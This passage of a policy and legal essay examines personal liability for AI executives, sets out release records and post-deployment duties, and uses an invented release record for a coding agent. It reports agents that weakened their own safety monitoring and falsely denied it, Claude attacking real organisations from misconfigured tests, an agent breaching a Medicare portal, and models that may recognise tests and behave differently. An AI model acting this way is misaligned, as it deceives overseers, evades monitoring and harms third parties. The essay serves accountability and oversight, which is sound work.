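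**A false statement.** The transparency report is untrue. Under the three state laws, the company would escape a penalty if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception already works like a small due diligence defence, and a lawmaker could extend both the ban and the exception to the officer who approves the report. The exception would then protect her if the head of testing had shown her a convincing but forged record of two weeks' work. It would not protect her here, because she cut the testing herself. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception, but the Act prohibits only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate, which a developer could not make in good faith.

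This offence is easy to prove and threatens few honest people, since a court need only compare the report with what happened. But it covers only the false report, not the decision to release the model. If the report had admitted to four days of testing, she would have committed no offence, even though the patients would still have died.

**Ignoring a known danger.** The prosecutor would have to prove that the officer read the tester's email, understood that people could be badly hurt and went ahead anyway. Her care would matter mostly as evidence that she was not reckless. She could show that she had asked two engineers to investigate and that they had found and fixed the cause. A separate due diligence defence would add little, and the prosecution should keep the burden of proof, because the charge accuses her of something close to deliberate wrongdoing.

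Few people would object to punishing an executive who knew of a danger and did nothing. Even SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have withdrawn its protection from a reckless developer. But if liability depends on what an executive knew, she is safer not opening a warning email. The quarterly reports in California and Illinois make it harder for her to stay ignorant. Lawmakers could go further and presume that the responsible officer has read a warning sent to her, unless she proves that it could not reasonably have reached her.

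All three state laws already penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so the prosecutor would only have to add that the officer was responsible for the release. The framework required two weeks of testing and the model got four days, so the court wouldn't need an expert to say how much testing is enough. The company also chose the rule itself, so she can't complain that it was unclear or impossible to follow. A due diligence defence would let her escape liability by proving that she ordered the full two weeks and checked that it was happening, but that a manager deceived her.

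The defence should also cover a justified departure, such as replacing an outdated test with a better one and recording why.

Liability for breaking promises gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer whose framework said "appropriate testing" would have committed no clear breach in this story. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting a federal official set minimum requirements for every framework. The California, New York and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act also share a second loophole, which is that a developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The officer could have cut the promise to four days on the morning of the release, and the public might not have learned of it until weeks later. If personal liability depends on the framework, a developer should have to publish a weakened version before releasing a model under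 it.

**Failing to take reasonable steps** is the offence closest to New Zealand's duty on officers. It covers everything the officer did and neglected to do, including the shortened testing, the unanswered email and any warning she avoided reading. A regulator could act before the agent reached the hospital. For this offence, a due diligence defence would change only the burden of proof. If a legislature wants the officer to prove that she took reasonable steps, it needs some other act for the prosecution to prove, such as releasing a model that created a serious risk of death.

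An officer facing a novel danger has some grounds for the common objection that nobody knows what reasonable steps are for a technology this new, and that she should not have to learn the standard at her own trial. The objection is much weaker if she halved a promised test twice over and ignored an email about break-ins. Courts should not borrow the FRONTIER Act's definition of an acceptable level of risk, under which a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would not make the standard much clearer, and an executive who expects her model to cure diseases could use it to justify almost anything.

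If the offence were causing the harm, the prosecutor would have to prove that the agent shut down the hospital, that patients died as a result and that the officer had authority over the release. With a due diligence defence, this would be strict liability in the Canadian sense, similar to the offence Slabe proposed for companies. The officer would have to account for every precaution within her control, so she would have good reason to look for dangers that the framework does not cover.

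But the law would apply only after patients had died, so an officer who was just as careless with a model that by luck harmed nobody would go unpunished. Causation is also harder to prove for an AI model than for a leaking valve, because a customer may have removed a safeguard or given the agent access it should never have had.

The argument for allowing no defence, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill, is much stronger when applied to companies than to individuals. Someone has to pay for the hospital's losses, and the developer profits from the model and can spread the cost through insurance. Industry-funded insurance pools paid roughly $71 million after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) describes insurance as a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it. But these reasons don't justify ruining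 a careful officer, whose savings would cover a tiny part of a billion-dollar loss. A legislature can make the company pay for harm regardless of fault and still let the officer prove that she took reasonable care.

A lawmaker can adopt more than one of these offences. The false-statement and framework offences are the easiest to add, because existing laws already define the company's breach and would need only a named officer and a defence. Neither covers an officer who writes a vague framework, follows it and describes it accurately, so the law also needs an offence of failing to take reasonable steps. States may have less room to act if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which would bar them from imposing new duties on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A state offence of releasing a model without reasonable care might survive, because it imposes none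 of those duties.

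## What an executive should do and record before deployment

An executive charged with releasing a model without reasonable care may have to explain, years later, what she knew on the day she approved it. Her best evidence is a release record, the documents showing who approved a deployment, on what evidence, over what objections and under what conditions. To produce one she would take eight steps, which apply New Zealand's six-part officer duty to a single decision:

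1. name the person who decides and a person who can refuse;
2. list the serious harms the model could cause;
3. set limits before any test results arrive;
4. get results from testers who don't answer to the product team;
5. pay for the safeguards;
6. hear objections;
7. decide, in writing;
8. set the conditions for withdrawing the model.

An executive should set and record the limit before she sees the test results. If she sees the results first, she can pick a limit that the model already meets, and a court will suspect that she did.

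### Who decides and who can refuse

The board should pass a resolution naming the officer who approves deployments and a second person who can refuse them. Only the board should be able to overrule a refusal. Otherwise the person with the most to gain from a launch may be the only one judging whether it is safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can proceed. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if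 it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2025) also gave a board committee the authority to delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, left approval to corporate governance bodies and named no individual officer.

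OpenAI's arrangement gives directors more power before a release and Anthropic's makes it clearer whom a court should question afterwards, but a developer could combine the two.

A resolution that names only a committee is weak because its members may give investigators different answers about who could have stopped the launch. Someone can also have the power to refuse a launch formally but not in practice. If the head of safety first sees the test results after the company has announced a launch date, her signature is little evidence that she could have refused.

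### Serious harms and limits

The list of harms should describe events specific enough to test, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's network while pursuing another task. A heading such as "cyber risk" is too broad to design a test around. If the records for a chatbot and for an agent that can run commands list the same harms, that suggests nobody considered what the agent could do by running commands.

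Comparing the list with other developers' frameworks is an easy way to find gaps. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks by users or for manipulation. Anthropic addresses other risks through its usage policy and separate research, so the difference doesn't prove neglect. But an executive who copied only Anthropic's thresholds into her release record would leave out the attack on the hospital.

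For each harm, the executive then decides which test result would make her hold the model back. Published frameworks are fairly vague about this. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Such vagueness is reasonable in a policy that has to cover models nobody has built yet, but an executive with one model and one set of tests can be more precise. For example, she can write that she will hold the model back unless the tests show that it breaks into other computers in fewer than one run in 10,000.

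The proof that an executive set limits for the model in advance is a dated file that staff lock before testing starts. The file is weak evidence if it contains only a promise of "acceptable risk", or if its edit history shows that someone loosened a limit after the first results. If there was a good reason to change a limit, the record should keep the old limit, the model's result against it, the reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it.

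Competition gives developers a reason to loosen the limits they set for themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while careless ones continue, the world could become less safe. OpenAI had moved in a similar direction in April 2025. Its earlier policy had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

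The argument may be right about the world's total risk, but an executive who relies on it is making a factual claim about someone else's model. Her record should show which model she compared with her own, what it can do and how she knows. Anthropic's policy requires an analysis of this kind, which takes long enough to write that it would be hard to add as an excuse just before launch.

The record should also state which version of the framework applied. Anthropic had five versions in force between late February and early July 2026. It promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, a stricter deadline than the 30 days the American state laws allow.

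### Testers and their tests

Testers should report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date, and their findings should reach the deciding executive without passing through the product team. The executive can prove this with the testers' original report, including methods and failed tests, and a chart of who reported to whom at the time. Her evidence is weak if she has only a product manager's slide. A court can compare the slide with the report and check whether the report ever reached her.

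Independent testers can still run weak tests. In an October 2024 review of how well it had followed its own policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). A dangerous model can look harmless when tested without these techniques. Anthropic thought the risk was low and began tracking the gaps.

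The review also found that one round of evaluations finished three days late because staff were improving them. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. A court that considered only whether the deadline was met would have penalised the delay, even though taking the time to improve the evaluations was the better decision.

An executive must also check that a report covers the model she plans to deploy. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each release, although it separately analyses a new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.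 In a later section on limitations, Anthropic concedes that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes. This layout lets an executive ask how much of the conclusion would still hold if any one claim were false.

### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose testers give a coding agent 300 tasks and watch for attempts to break into computers unrelated to the task. They see none and report zero failures in 300 trials.

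If the agent failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely. The test therefore supports an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. It provides little evidence about lower rates, since an agent that failed once in a thousand runs would pass the same test 74 per cent of the time.

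After *n* trials without a failure, the bound is the failure rate *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, it is close to 3 divided by *n*. The executive can multiply this bound by the number of runs she expects.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
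| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

The agent may never break into anything, but 300 trials are too few to distinguish it from one that will do so 100,000 times. If the agent is too slow and expensive to test three million times, the executive can allow fewer runs in deployment at first and rely more on safeguards that work even when the agent misbehaves.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers wrote 30 tasks and ran each one ten times, and the agent did much the same thing on every repeat, they have closer to 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10 per cent. If somebody dismissed one failure as a glitch, counting it raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Testing 300 ordinary requests also provides little evidence of how the agent will respond to a criminal who tries a thousand wordings until one works.

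A model that recognises tests causes a deeper problem. Suppose the agent spots 90 per cent of the trials as tests, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real work for a test. Only about 30 of the 300 trials then provide evidence about real use. The bound rises to about 10 per cent, which is consistent with about a million failures in 10 million runs. Even 3 million clean trials would support a bound of only one in 100,000. If the agent recognises every trial, no number of clean trials can support a bound.

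In practice nobody knows the 90 per cent figure. Testers can count how often a model mentions that it is being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its report that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". An executive who has read such a warning should want more tests and also evidence from real work under tight restrictions.

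### Paying for safeguards

The executive should record what the safeguards team asked for, what it got, when people started and what they finished. If she refused part of the request, she should write down why. A budget line proves only that someone approved the money. Her evidence is weak if she announced a generous budget but payroll and computing logs show that the jobs stayed empty or that managers moved the engineers back to product work before the launch.

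In November 2026, Anthropic transferred more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This was a considerable sacrifice for a company racing its competitors, and Anthropic has disclosed it publicly. To use the transfer as evidence of due diligence, the company would still need a second document showing which safeguards those employees delivered and whether they worked.

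### Hearing objections

Each objector should write the objection in her own words, and the deciding officer should answer it in writing before deciding. Under Anthropic's policy, internal feedback on a risk report goes with the report to the chief executive and the scaling officer, and later to the board and the trust, so directors can read the criticism as well as the conclusion. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive these reports does not answer to the scaling officer.

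Recorded dissent can hurt an executive who ignored it, but she can show reasonable care without agreeing with every objector. If a tester warned that the agent might attack other computers, and she replied that engineers had since blocked its access to them and attached a test result, the record of that exchange helps her. If the exchange wasn't recorded, the prosecutor could still call the tester as a witness, and the executive would have nothing written at the time to show the court how she replied.

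In a weak process for recording objections, staff get four hours on a Friday afternoon to comment, or the product lead summarises their views. The weakness becomes clear when engineers' messages from that week contain arguments missing from the record. A court should be suspicious if staff argued over a model for a month and the file contains no objections.

### The decision, including a decision to wait

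The deciding officer should sign a page that lists the options she considered, including waiting, and explains her choice. If she departs from her advisers' recommendation, as OpenAI's leadership can, the page should include the recommendation and her reason for rejecting it. Dates can show that the page was written to justify a decision already made. For example, a company that booked its launch event before the testers reported had probably already decided to deploy.

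On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that developers need to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced the paragraph in which Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted him as saying that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

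The announcement has much of what a record needs: a decision, a reason, a date and a possible extension. But the paragraph sets no measurable standard for being satisfied. An internal record should set one. Otherwise, the company could declare itself satisfied in January with whatever it had managed to do.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. No public evidence settles this. A training schedule from before the decision, showing a November start, would largely settle it, and a court could demand to see one.

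Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project put the median delay in dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, partly because other research continues during the pause. The group thought this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new AI model for AI research. The group's model estimates that the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout.

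The two-to-three-day figure matters less to an executive's defence than how the company used the time. The figure estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive, whereas Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve security and alignment. If engineers spend six weeks fixing a security flaw that could have let thieves steal the model's weights, the wait was worthwhile even if it slowed the race by only a few hours. A wait in which they fix nothing is not evidence that the executive took care, however long it lasts.

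The same essay describes two decisions closer to deployment. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that screen for misuse were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited internal use of one model while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring.

### Conditions for withdrawal

Before release, the officer should write down which events will make the company restrict or withdraw the model, who can act on them and how fast. A useful condition might be that after one confirmed break-in, the engineer on call cuts off the agent's internet access within 15 minutes without asking anyone. As proof, the officer should keep the signed condition and the log of a rehearsal. A promise to "monitor and respond appropriately" is too weak. In a drill at 3 am, the engineer on duty wouldn't know what counts as serious or might not have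 the access to shut anything off.

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it. The executive then can't rely on the eighth step, so the earlier limits have to be stricter.

### Using a model inside the company

The first record has to exist before dangerous testing begins, because a model can access external systems before it is released. The record can be short, but someone should have approved the test environment and checked that the model couldn't leave it. One of OpenAI's unreleased models accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI then paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run, a later stage of training, and began preparing another version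 of its Preparedness Framework.

Wider internal use needs its own, fuller record, and some of the steps change. The list of harms should include the model stealing its own weights, weakening the software that monitors it, or planting flaws in its successor. Researchers want the model for their own work, which gives them the same stake in deployment as the product team, so the testers shouldn't answer to the head of research either. Withdrawing the model means revoking its passwords and access and having people review the code it has already written.

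Anthropic has a review process before internal deployment, but its policy allows 30 days to publish an analysis after the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. An executive can't wait that long to make her own record, because a capable agent could do a great deal inside the company in 30 days.

Internal use also gets less outside scrutiny, which makes a weak approval process more tempting. Typically a few engineers get early access to try the model, their colleagues ask for it too, and within weeks half the company depends on a model that nobody formally approved. This spread is easy to see in the access logs. The officer's approval of a trial for 40 people was a formality if 600 were already using the model that day.

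### An invented release record

The company, people, model and figures in this example are all invented. Fernhill AI wants to sell a coding agent called Alder 3.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Alder 3, build 3.0.7, for up to 400 business customers and 200,000 runs in the first month |
| Who decides | Maria Lund, chief operating officer, who controls the testing budget (board resolution of 4 January 2027) |
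| Who can refuse | Tomas Reyes, head of safety. Only the board can overrule him |
| Framework | Version 2.3, in force since 1 December 2026 |
| Serious harms | Alder breaks into a computer outside its task. Alder helps a customer attack a hospital |
| Limits, locked on 11 January | Hold back unless tests support a 95% bound of 1 break-in per 10,000 runs. Hold back if hired hackers get a working attack on hospital software from Alder within 100 hours |
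| Results, 18 January to 26 February | Testers answer to Reyes. No break-ins in 36,000 independent runs. Alder mentioned being tested in 4,320, which testers excluded. The other 31,680 give a bound of about 1 in 10,600. The hackers got no working attack |
| What remains uncertain | The bound still allows about 19 break-ins in 200,000 runs, and more if Alder recognises tests without mentioning it |
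| Safeguards | The team asked for six engineers for eight weeks and got them on 4 January. They finished a network block on 24 February. Testers tried to get past it the next day and failed |
| Objection | Ana Osei, tester: "We can't tell how often Alder recognises a test. Cut off its internet access completely." |
| Reply | Lund accepted this in part. The block now allows only 12 software download sites. A complete ban would stop Alder installing the tools it needs |
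| Internal use | Separate record of 1 March. Forty engineers used Alder for two weeks, without access to model weights or monitoring software. No break-ins in 6,000 runs |
| Decision, 22 March | Lund considered 400 customers, 40 customers or waiting a month. She chose 40 customers for two weeks, because real use may reveal what the tests missed. Expansion to 400 needs a new signature |
| Withdrawal | After one confirmed break-in, the engineer on call shuts off Alder for all customers within 15 minutes, without asking Lund. A rehearsal at 3 am on 16 March took 11 minutes. Lund and Reyes must both approve its return |
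| Signatures | Maria Lund and Tomas Reyes, 22 March 2027. The board received a copy the same day |

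## Checking safeguards and answering warnings after deployment

An executive who signs a release record knows how the model behaved in tests. Within weeks she can find out how it behaves in use, and a court will expect her to have looked. The Port of Auckland had safety systems too, but its chief executive didn't learn from them what lashers did on the night shift. An executive who wants to avoid ending up in his position has six duties for as long as the model runs, most of which also apply while staff are still testing it.

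| Duty | Records to keep | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Check that safeguards work in use | Results of attempts to defeat them, and a list of running agents showing which ones the monitors cover | Reports count alerts but leave out the agents that nobody watches |
| Bring bad news to someone who can act | The original warning and the time it reached each person | The executive sees only a monthly summary |
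| Set deadlines for answering it | The time of each alert, reply and decision | Warnings stay "under review" and belong to nobody |
| Keep the power to stop the model | Logs of rehearsals, real stops and false alarms | The engineer on call has to find a vice-president first |
| Tell regulators and victims | When staff confirmed the harm and when they told each victim | Victims learn about it from the press |
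| Confirm that the repair worked | A replay of the original failure, run by someone who didn't build the repair | Staff close the case on the day they install the fix |

### Sealed tests that were not sealed

Anthropic regularly tests whether its Claude models can break into computers. The targets are fictional companies on networks that should have no connection to the internet, and the models run without the safeguards used in the public versions. Irregular, an outside partner, built some of these test environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but when it looked for its fictional targets, it ended up attacking real organisations.

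Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. In one, Claude obtained login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, it put malicious software in a public repository for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January.

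Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until July. In its July account, Anthropic named no executive and did not explain who had approved the environments or what Irregular had promised about them. It attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. That account does not show whether any individual was careless.

The case shows what an executive should ask for. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching the logs would have had time to notice. Anthropic listed precautions that could have helped, including live monitoring, more thorough reading of the transcripts, and checking every route to the internet before the tests began. The simplest version of that last check is trying to load a web page from inside the test network. An executive who relies on an outside testing firm still has to make sure someone does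 this check, for the same reason that hiring a contractor was not in itself a defence for the city of Sault Ste. Marie.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

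For an executive, the false denial matters more than the motive, because it means she can't check a safeguard by asking the agent. Rein (2026) made a similar point two weeks earlier in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Rein argued that developers should treat an agent's transcripts and stated reasoning as untrusted, and should protect the systems that record them as critical security equipment. Agents still seemed fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and the recent incidents had left plenty of evidence. An executive can preserve such evidence by keeping the logs on machines the agents can't change.

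Monitors also have vulnerabilities that nobody finds until someone attacks them. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new ones. In October METR published similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked for three weeks with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Even a good monitor can't catch misbehaviour by agents it doesn't cover. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists failures Anthropic disclosed in August, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

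The dates of OpenAI's disclosure and METR's results show that the company was on notice of these problems by late October, though not when any particular executive learned of them. If an agent weakens its monitoring again, the executive responsible will have to show what she changed after that.

### Getting a warning to someone in time

Rein links to OpenAI's account of an agent that reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Someone stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

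Starting a review within eighteen minutes is fast, but taking nearly three hours to stop the model may be too slow. Claude's malicious software was public for about an hour before the repository's own security system removed it. With OpenAI's response times, a person would have been reading the alert while the software was still available, but the model would have kept running for more than an hour and a half after the software was removed. The log should record what happened between the start of the review and the stop. The reviewer may have been deciding whether the alert was real or looking for someone with permission to act, and an executive would fix those two problems differently.

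She should set each deadline by how fast the harm could spread. An alert about an agent that can reach external computers needs an answer within minutes. If a researcher argues in a memo that a test is unsound, the answer can take a week or two but must come before the next release. If nobody answers an urgent alert in time, the agent should lose its access automatically.

Delaware judges treat only very clear warnings as red flags. An executive who has to prove reasonable care must also answer the ambiguous ones, because most warnings about a new model will be ambiguous.

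Some warnings come from other companies. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own tests, which is how it found the first three incidents. Lowenstein, a law firm, advised companies that use AI agents that two disclosures in nine days did not prove an industry pattern but made the risk "no longer hypothetical". Since then, an executive whose company runs similar tests can hardly say that an escape was unforeseeable, and she should have a dated note showing that someone checked those tests.

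### Staff warnings and the dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers often notice a problem before any monitor does. They need a way to report it without going through the manager whose launch it would delay, and protection from punishment for doing so. California and Illinois already require companies to let some staff report anonymously, but an anonymous report is hard to follow up. Researchers who are willing to give their names should also be able to write to a director, get an answer by a fixed date, and keep copies of their report and the answer.

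On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

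The two accounts are partly compatible, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. The public statements don't establish whether that happened or what any executive knew or intended. The best evidence would be the policy in force at the time, the messages, and how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rule for reasons unrelated to safety.

Developers have secrets to protect, including details that would help an attacker, but staff should know in advance what they can tell an evaluator. Anthropic's agreement with METR on investigating the test incidents allows employees to share confidential information with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published five weeks after the dismissals, includes a protocol on discussions between employees and assessors. Written permission of this kind protects the researcher and also the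 executive, who can then show that a later dismissal enforced a rule everyone understood. If the executive wants to dismiss someone who has recently raised a safety concern, a director with no stake in the launch should review the evidence first.

### Stopping a model that people rely on

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day reviewers first saw transcripts suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents the next day. Anthropic was right to stop the tests first, because they could wait and continuing them risked another break-in that could not be undone.

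OpenAI has also shown that it can stop work at great expense. On 7 August it said it had paused parts of its Astra model's development after tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On 18 August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily reported three days later.

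The company's leaders need to take part in decisions like these. An on-call engineer may have to cut off an agent alone at night, so she has to know that nobody will blame her for a false alarm. If the log shows no false alarms in a year, engineers are probably waiting until they are certain before they act.

A model in public use is harder to stop than a test, because customers may depend on it. If a hospital uses an agent to manage its appointments, switching the agent off without warning could hurt patients. The executive should prepare smaller steps, such as removing the agent's internet access or moving customers back to an older model, and rehearse them with real customers' systems in mind. Before agreeing to retire an older model, she should consider that the company will no longer be able to move customers back to it.

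### Telling victims and the authorities

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

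Those dates don't show when anyone at OpenAI discovered the breach or who decided when to report it. If a monitor caught it in June and a manager kept quiet, the failure was in reporting, and an executive who knew would have almost no defence. If staff first found it while searching old logs in September, they may have told the government promptly, and the failure was in detection. An executive could be blameless in either case if someone below her hid the alert and she had taken reasonable steps to prevent that. To tell which happened, a court would need the alert log and the first internal message that mentions the portal.

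By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Other developers can learn from such reports even when they appear months later, but a victim needs to know about an incident much sooner.

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July, notified the organisations on Monday and published its account on Thursday. It had trouble reaching one of the three. The other two had not detected the break-ins, so they had no reason to change the exposed passwords until Anthropic contacted them. An executive should therefore aim to warn victims within a day of confirming a break-in, including at weekends, and tell the authorities then too, even where the statutory deadline is later. The first message can be short, as long as it covers which system the model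 entered, when, what it took and what the developer still doesn't know.

Early reports will contain mistakes. In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after further tests suggested that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

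A court shouldn't hold a quick correction against an executive, or lawyers will advise every client to stay silent until the investigation ends. But the July account went further than it had to, because Anthropic could have told the victims and the public what the model did while leaving open why it did it.

### Proving that the repair worked

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Staff found those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found no other case as serious.

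An executive shouldn't close an incident after one search, especially if the people searching also built the tests. Here, preparing evidence for an outsider exposed the gap. The larger search relied on Claude to judge other Claude transcripts, so people should read a random sample of those it cleared.

By early September Anthropic had announced live monitoring, better-protected test environments and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). It also tested its monitors against the three main incidents, which revealed a gap that a list of new safeguards would not have shown. The new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. A different set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the malicious software because it relied on Claude's reasoning that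 the environment was simulated and nobody could be hurt.

The models have improved, but not enough to rely on. When Anthropic recreated the episode in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the software, took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, repeated runs in a wrongly connected environment would still produce attacks, so the company needs a reliable barrier around the tests. An executive who recorded only the improvement would have missed this need.

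### What outside assessors can see and publish

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

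An executive who deployed a model in July could cite this review in her defence. She couldn't reuse it for a more capable successor, because its main reason for reassurance disappears as models become more capable. The criticism of the monitoring is also a written warning, and she would need to show how she responded to it.

The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote but did neither, although METR made small changes after Anthropic commented. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like that of employees. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according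 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

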